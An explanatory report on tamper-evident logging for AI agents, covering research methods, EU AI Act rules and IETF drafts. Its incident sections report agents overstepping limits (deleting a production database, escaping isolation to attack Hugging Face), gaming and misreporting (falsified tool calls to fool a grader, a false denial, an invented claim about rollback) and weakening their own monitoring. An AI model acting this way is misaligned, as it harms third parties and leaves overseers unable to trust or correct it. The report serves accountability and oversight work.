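Nian and colleagues have not scored any system on all five dimensions. Their evidence comes from three separate tools of their own, and they do not say what share of recorded actions would be enough. One tool scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and reported 617 possible security faults, which is at best indirect evidence about logging. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, automatic sorting classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms.

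### Recovering authorship when the log is gone

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives, for instance after someone pastes it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) presents a method for working out which of several agents wrote each part. As each agent writes, software slightly shifts the agent's choice of words in a pattern that depends on that agent's secret key. An auditor who has all the keys can search the text for these patterns.

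Nian and colleagues report that, in groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was 22–24%, while the methods they compared it with reached at most about 4%. An accuracy of 22–24% is still far too low to settle a dispute about responsibility.

The method works only if the patterns are in the text from the start. It also recovers only authorship. It might show which agent wrote "paid A and B, no problems", but it could not reveal the €1,500 payment. Nian and colleagues add that no analysis can restore a detail that left no trace in the surviving material. They tested accidental damage to the text, and leave open how well the method would work if someone tried to remove the patterns.

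### Measuring completeness

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most research is about making logs immutable, and instead considers whether a log stays complete under real load. *No Decision Without a Record* measured completeness directly for a service that allows or refuses an agent's tool calls.

The service writes each decision to a database and waits until the entry is on disk before it answers. Without this wait, a database crash could erase the record of a refund that the agent had already issued. If the service can't write the entry, it returns an error instead of a decision.

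The test program sent 155,946 requests over 70 runs. Most runs included deliberate faults, in which a component crashed, froze, slowed down or was cut off, or the disk filled up. The program kept its own list of the answers it received and compared this list with the log after each run. Each of the 125,112 decisions it received was in the log exactly once.

To check that the comparison could detect a loss, the experiment included five runs in which the database confirmed entries before they reached the disk. Crashes erased seven decisions that the test program had already received, at least one in each run. The hash chains still passed verification every time.

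This is good evidence about the faults tested, though each had only five runs, all on one laptop. The log also contained decisions that the agent's software may never have acted on. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the answer never arrived, and another 4,548 answers came after the two-second limit at which the product's client software gives up. An auditor therefore can't conclude from an "allowed" entry that the payment took place.

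The guarantee limits each customer to about 58 decisions per second before delays become long, and when the database is down, an agent under the strict setting can't use its tools at all. By default, the product lets calls go ahead during an outage and records that they ran without a decision. Other systems accept gaps more readily. For example, NovaFabric, a recorder that the study cites, drops events rather than delay the agent. A firm could reasonably use the strict setting for payments and a looser one for web searches.

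The experiment assumed that every tool call went through the service. Testing that assumption requires a record made outside the service. The study points to guardscope, a tool that uses the operating system's record of an agent's actions to find which ones a control checked and which bypassed it.

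## What incidents show about agents' records

In an experiment, researchers know which records are false because they falsified them, but investigators of a real incident have no clean copy and must work with whatever records different parties happened to keep. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents gave a false account of events or falsified their own traces.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a web app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's production database, although Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), as copied in the AI Incident Database. When Lemkin pressed it, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission, according to Tom's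 Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback function could not restore it. But the rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in an 18 July post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces. Replit's quick-start guide also listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses, in a passage that The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes.

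It is unclear whether the agent invented its answer or didn't know about the option. Lemkin considered both possible, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while a report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit, though both accounts may be describing the same rollback.

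The agent's statement that it panicked is weak evidence of why it deleted the database, since the agent may have come up with that explanation afterwards. The commands it ran would be better evidence. However, Replit's guide lists the conversation with the agent among the things that a rollback returns to an earlier state, so restoring the data could erase the agent's memory of those commands and of the deletion itself. An investigator would therefore need a log that the rollback doesn't change.

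SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones and improve its rollback system. Separating the databases makes a similar deletion less likely, but the agent's account of a deletion would be no more reliable than before.

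### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them left each other messages in a shared software store, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

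OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the intrusion. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

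On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were using the software store as a message board. The staff did not recognise the importance of this evidence, and those on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, quotes the software developer Brian Kuan on Hugging Face's write-up of the attack. According to Kuan, Hugging Face reported about 17,600 actions over five days, too many to reconstruct by hand, and said it could retrieve only some of the agents' logs.

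### Which traces the investigators received

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked mainly from about 1,300 traces, which included the agents' reasoning, and from a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI assured them the traces were unredacted, and they noticed no sign of redaction.

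OpenAI had also chosen the traces. The first set, of about 285, came from a search for signs of the intrusion. To check how much the set missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

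OpenAI then supplied 1,196 traces, selected by a simple search for the message board's location. Some were already in the first set. The investigators drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to an agent or a script in the set, but could not attribute the last one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the traces contained a bit over 90% of it. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the agents' true share could be about 95%, and the traces could contain anywhere from about 86% to 97% of the activity.

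This test used the board as an outside record, so it would not reveal that an agent's trace was missing if the agent never posted there. Agents also communicated through other channels, though the investigators believe these carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

Some gaps occurred when the container an agent ran in was reset. The agent's recent history disappeared from its trace and its memory returned to an earlier state, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages fell into such a gap. Both came from the same agent, which later noticed messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Its memory matched its trace, and only the board showed that both were incomplete. The investigators estimate that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents had found the board.

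The board also had weaknesses as a record. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators found attempts to edit or delete messages but no successful ones. They consider it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, but they can't rule it out because they had no traces from 19 July. OpenAI had limited the investigation to a period ending on 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also pointed out.

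### Rebuilding the order of events

Each trace had an approximate start and end time, but the individual actions had no timestamps. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them in the time available, so they estimated the times from the traces:

1. They searched for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a fresh reply from a web server.
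2. They discarded readings that conflicted with the order of the trace or with its start and end times.
3. They spread the steps between two readings evenly over the time between them.

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 300. The method dates step 250 to 14:05. If one slow command between steps 200 and 250 took nine of those ten minutes, step 250 happened after 14:09.

To test the method, the investigators hid a known reading and estimated it from the others. Over about 139,000 such tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. This test favours the method because clock readings tend to cluster, so a hidden reading usually has others close by. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten clock readings among them were accurate to within seconds, and the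 ten estimates between readings were accurate to within a few minutes. Near the start or end of a trace, the estimates may be wrong by hours.

Many of the clock readings existed only because agents had reached the internet, which they were not supposed to do. The method would have worked less well on agents that stayed inside their sandbox.

OpenAI's technical report lists times for some of the same events, which allows a further comparison:

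| Event | Investigators' time (UTC) | OpenAI's time (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds Hugging Face credentials and posts them | 10 July, about 09:40 | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 16:07 |

The times agree closely, but Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies' timelines, so the agreement may not be independent. For the first event, OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials, while the investigators count two.

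The order of the attack's main stages is therefore fairly certain, because they were hours apart. It is less certain which agent acted first when several were working on the same problem. For example, at least three agents appear to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose technique spread did, but the investigators acknowledge that wrong timestamps could explain this.

### False tool calls in the traces

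At least 96 of the traces, or just over 7%, contain tool calls that agents falsified to deceive an automatic grader they expected to read the traces. The cases the investigators found were all small tests, and were easy to recognise because the recorded output could not have come from the recorded command. The investigators also searched for subtler falsifications and found none, but this is limited reassurance because a skilful falsification would be difficult to find.

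The true number is probably higher than 96. The traces were so long that the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and it missed falsifications they knew about from other evidence. An earlier search for deceptive behaviour had not found the falsified tool calls. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose trace it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no instance of the model deliberately misleading them, but they couldn't rule it out.

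Agents often edited log files that they could reach, although they usually realised that a grader would probably use a different record. The investigators worked from traces recorded by a separate mechanism, and found no successful changes to earlier entries in them. They also found no sign that agents had falsified their written reasoning, which often described their attempts at deception openly.

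OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Critics consider this statement refuted because the traces OpenAI gave the investigators contain false tool calls. The statement may be literally true of the graders, since OpenAI's grader did not read traces in this test and a false entry could not have affected its grading. The critics have a stronger case about the monitors. Any monitor that read the same traces would have received the false entries, and OpenAI's statement doesn't identify the logs its monitors use. The investigators' report does not address the statement because they had not seen OpenAI's report before both appeared on 26 August.

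Others objected to the terms of the investigation. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates aircraft accidents. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

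### OpenAI, October 2026

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company thought the behaviour might be harmless, excessive persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

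OpenAI needed other evidence that the agent had changed the monitoring to recognise the denial as false. A history of changes to the monitor's settings, kept by a system that the agent cannot edit, would be better evidence than the weakened monitor's output, since the change may have reduced what the monitor recorded. Such a history could show that the agent made the change, but not whether it lied or had lost the change from its context.

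### What signed records would have changed

After the reports on the Hugging Face attack, critics proposed three protections for agents' traces. The first is to run the program that executes tool calls outside the agent's reach and have it sign a record of each call. The second is to timestamp these records, link them in a hash chain with forward integrity, and keep them in storage that survives a reset. The third is to use remote attestation for any machine that receives a model or credentials.

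These protections would have closed some of the gaps in the three cases:

| Gap in the evidence | Would the proposal have closed it? |
|---|---|
| Replit: which commands deleted the database | Yes |
| Replit: whether a rollback was possible | No, because this was a question about the product and not about a past action |
| Hugging Face: no times for individual actions | Yes |
| Hugging Face: activity lost in resets | Yes, if each record reached another machine before the reset |
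| Hugging Face: false tool calls | Only in part |
| Hugging Face: traces outside OpenAI's selection | No, unless someone also kept a list of all runs |
| OpenAI, October: the false denial | Yes, if the change to the monitoring was a recorded action |

The false tool calls are the hardest case. OpenAI reports that some agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so the signing program and its key would have had to be on a different machine. Even then, the program could only sign what it received, so exposing a false output would take a record from another source, such as the network or the service the command contacted. Attestation doesn't solve this either, because it checks software only when it loads.

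Missing traces need a different remedy, because a hash chain in each selected trace would not have revealed how many other traces existed. If OpenAI had registered each run with an outside party when the run started, the investigators could have compared the list of runs with the traces they received. Instead, they had to estimate the missing share from the message board, and OpenAI had to collect a second set of traces.

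Kuan's halo-record, a free program for logging agents' actions, implements part of the proposal. It writes a hash-chained log that an outside witness can anchor. Zorz notes that Kuan intends to fund the project by running such a witness as a service, so Kuan has a commercial interest in arguing for outside witnesses. The program runs inside the agent's own software, where it would have been vulnerable to the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

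Signatures also have no effect unless someone checks them. After one of the attacking agents accidentally posted a message under another's name, several began to sign their messages. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and posted 429 signed messages, out of more than 63,000. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed instruction without verifying it. Agents also could not confirm who had published a key.

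Better records would not have led OpenAI's staff to stop the test on 27 June, or made 1,300 long traces quick to read. OpenAI's plan addresses these problems more directly, with stricter isolation, more sensors on the machines that run agents, and automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning, meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents reasoned openly about their actions. But the plan does not mention signed or chained logs, so the monitoring would be less reliable against agents that falsify their tool calls without mentioning it in their reasoning.

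### Why the cases cannot give a failure rate

The 7% rate of falsified records comes from an unrepresentative group and can't be generalized to all agents. The 1,300 traces came almost entirely from agents that had used the message board, where the technique for falsifying tool calls was available. Most of these agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. The figure excludes the tens of thousands of agents in the same test that never found the board. The 96 cases are also not independent, because many of the agents copied one another.

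The Replit case doesn't show how often Replit's agent misdescribes its actions or its options. Nobody has counted how often it described them correctly in the same period, and users rarely publish screenshots of accurate answers.

Incidents also become known only when other evidence contradicts the agent. Lemkin learned that the agent was wrong because the rollback worked, and OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion with the help of Hugging Face's records. Published cases could therefore understate how often agents' records are false, although the attention given to dramatic cases could make such failures seem more common than they are.

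METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. It has documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies, The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To estimate how often incidents occur, the companies would also have to count the runs in which nothing went wrong and check a random sample of those runs against outside records.

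## What laws and standards require of agent logs

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. The Act's article on logging doesn't mention tamper evidence. Several technical proposals call for it, but they are voluntary.

### The EU AI Act

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I lists the product laws, such as the one on medical devices. Paying invoices isn't an Annex III use, so the firm in the payments example would probably have no logging duty under the Act, but it would have one if it used an agent to screen job applicants.

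Under the logging rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and it must support monitoring by the deployer and the provider (the company that puts the system on the market). The rule sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

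For other systems, companies have to work out which events are relevant. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. On that reading, a high-risk system's log would be inadequate if it left out the answer to a request for approval, like the one at 09:06, though Article 12 itself doesn't mention approvals.

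Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A log may therefore have been deleted by the time someone discovers a problem eight months later.

### When the rules apply

These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses, and many pages still give that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them:

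- **2 December 2027** for Annex III uses
- **2 August 2028** for AI in Annex I products

The reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The text of Articles 12, 19 and 26 stayed the same.

The rules apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Developers often replace the model behind an agent, and the regulation doesn't specify whether this counts as a significant change. The Commission can also limit the logging duties for Annex I products where the product's own legislation gives equivalent protection.

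### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a log to be tamper-evident. Its wording would allow a plain text file that the agent can edit, though the Act's cybersecurity requirements might prohibit this.

It also doesn't specify who writes the log, so the harness can be the only writer. In that case, nobody can confirm from the log alone that it is complete.

It also has no rule for which record prevails in a dispute. If a high-risk system's log showed payments of €14,000 and the bank's ledger showed €15,500, a court would have to weigh both as evidence.

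The Act gives some authorities power over existing records. The EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Under the 2026 amendments, it can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and order it to retain data beyond the usual period. It can also fine a company for supplying incorrect or incomplete information. Fines may deter companies from falsifying logs, but the AI Office would first have to discover the falsification. Retention orders also can't recover entries that were never written.

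### Standards and internet drafts

Technical standards could supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU has published a European standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. In July 2026, the EU still described the supporting standards as delayed.

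Other proposals are drafts submitted to the IETF. An internet draft has no legal force of its own and could bind a company only if a contract or law adopted it. The word "MUST" in a draft marks what software has to do to conform to that draft. Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them, and the IETF says they should be cited only as "work in progress".

The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. WIMSE, the IETF working group on software identity, adopted the draft, which now continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group is still working on the text, so it can change.

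*AI-Auth*, the July text that preceded the working group's version, requires durable, tamper-evident audit records. Each record must identify the agent, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision to allow or refuse it, and the time. The records need not include the action's result, so a log could conform if it showed that the agent had permission to pay €9,800 but not whether the bank made the payment. Each organisation decides how long to keep the records.

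The same text has a stricter rule on approvals. An approval must lead to a verifiable grant from an authorisation server, the service that issues the agent's permissions, so a click in the agent's own interface isn't sufficient authorisation. In the payments example, that server could show whether anyone had answered the 09:06 request, even if the harness had lost the reply.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is an individual draft that proposes a complete log format. Entries must form a hash chain, but signatures are optional. Before a high-risk system makes a payment, the log must contain the decision to authorise it, and a second entry records the outcome. The first version, published in March, had no rules on when to write an entry or who should write it. Sharif added both in the August revision after comments from developers.

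Conforming to this draft wouldn't guarantee compliance with the AI Act. The August revision still gives August 2026 as the starting date, wrongly states that Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards, and misdescribes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes. Because of these errors, the draft's statement that hash chains satisfy the "record integrity requirements" of prEN 18229-1 is weak evidence of what that standard contains.

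### Which rules ask for a second writer

The AI Act doesn't require a party outside the agent and its harness to keep a record. *AI-Auth* recommends comparing events across agents, tools and services, which would help with reconciliation, but it doesn't require a separate party to record them.

Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log for agents whose identity an authority has certified. Agents with weaker credentials may write their own. Sharif argues that a separate component has no incentive to omit or alter entries. This is reasonable if the agent is suspected of tampering, but if the firm runs the gateway and wants to hide the €1,500 payment, the gateway is no more independent than the harness. *AGTP-LOG*, a draft from May 2026, has a similar limit, because the platform that runs the log also signs the entries and could therefore forge them, though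 an agent can't.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) most clearly calls for records written by someone other than the agent. In its example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. In the proposed design, the user's software, each agent and each outside service record their own part under a shared identifier, so an investigator can find where the request changed. A service records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. A separate auditing service collects and signs the records.

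Kühlewind and Birkholz's design has a weaker option that lets the machine running the agent also record it, if that machine registers the entries with an outside transparency log. Registration exposes later changes to the entries but not omissions. They acknowledge that the design can't handle an outside service that refuses to record, or collusion among all the parties.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Tamper evidence | Second writer |
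|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law, but not yet applicable | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| *AI-Auth* | Replaced by a working-group draft | Required | Not required |
| Sharif | Individual draft | Hash chain required | Recommended for agents with certified identities |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft | Transparency log, partly optional | Central to the design, with a weaker option |

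### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

Agents' logs often contain names, messages and bank details. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it, and often gives people a right to have it erased. The AI Act leaves these rules in place. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organisation has a legal duty to keep, so a company could probably refuse to erase a log entry that the AI Act requires it to retain. The invoice firm would need another reason to refuse, such as a duty under tax law.

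Erasing an entry normally breaks the hash chain. A firm can avoid this by destroying an encryption key instead:

1. The harness encrypts each entry with a separate random key.
2. It hashes the encrypted entry into the chain and stores the key elsewhere.
3. To erase the entry, the firm destroys every copy of the key.

The encrypted bytes stay the same, so the chain still matches its anchors, but nobody can read the entry. This works even on write-once storage.

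Sharif proposes a different method, which replaces the erased entry with a marker that keeps the original's hash. The checking program then accepts the break in the chain. A firm could misuse either method to hide the 09:05 refusal by claiming that it had received an erasure request. The firm should therefore record who requested and approved each erasure, and an outside party should hold a copy of that record.

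The GDPR doesn't define erasure, and whether destroying the key counts is unsettled. Data are personal if anyone is reasonably likely to be able to link them to a person. A forgotten backup of the key would make the entry readable again, and a future weakness in the encryption might too. The surrounding data can also be revealing. For example, Sharif's marker keeps the time of the original entry, which could show when a particular employee was working.

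The fingerprint may be a problem too. Sharif keeps a hash of the original content and states that it can't be reversed. But someone can guess short, predictable content and check each guess against the hash. Suppose an entry contains only the name of one of 500 known suppliers and an amount up to €20,000. With 2 million possible amounts in cents, there are a billion possible entries, and a computer that tests ten million a second would try them all in 100 seconds. Hashing the encrypted entry prevents this, because anyone guessing would also need the key. An even safer approach is to keep names in a separate table, where the firm can delete them, and put only random references in the log.

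Separate keys also let a firm disclose single entries. If the Merkle tree contains hashes of the encrypted entries, the firm can show an auditor the 09:10 payment by handing over that encrypted entry, its key and an inclusion proof. The other five entries stay unreadable. The hashed data should include a fingerprint of the key, because some common encryption methods let a dishonest writer prepare one ciphertext that decrypts to different texts under two different keys. The auditor should choose which entries to open, since the firm could otherwise disclose only harmless ones.

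### Cost, surveillance and trade secrets

One objection is cost, since companies have to store the logs, manage the keys and pay people to investigate discrepancies. The EU accepted that complying with the AI Act had been a heavier burden than expected. Sharif's format adds to the volume by requiring two entries for every payment by a high-risk system. The best reply is that computing costs were low in the measured prototypes, and a firm can limit the strictest logging to consequential actions. The invoice firm already receives its bank's ledger, so its second record costs almost nothing. The reply is weaker when a person or a model has to read the work, because review is then the main expense.

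A log of an agent's work also records the people who instruct it, approve its actions and overrule it. An employer could use it to monitor how quickly they respond or how often they make mistakes. Sharif recommends pseudonyms for operators, but in a firm where only two people approve payments, the work schedule would probably reveal who they were. Encrypting the fields that identify operators so that only an outside auditor can read them gives better protection, as does a rule that limits their use to investigations. The log can also protect employees. If it shows that the €1,500 payment was made with the agent's credentials, it could clear an employee whom the firm had blamed.

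Agent logs can expose trade secrets, since prompts and tool calls can reveal prices, suppliers and plans. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that even the identifiers that link records across companies can expose the size and structure of a workflow and the parties involved. They suggest replacing these identifiers with opaque ones at a company's boundary and registering only hashes of sensitive content. A registered hash still reveals when something happened, so a competitor could count a firm's transactions if the firm registered each one publicly. The firm could hide the number and timing of its transactions by depositing one anchor every few minutes, whether or not the agent has done anything.
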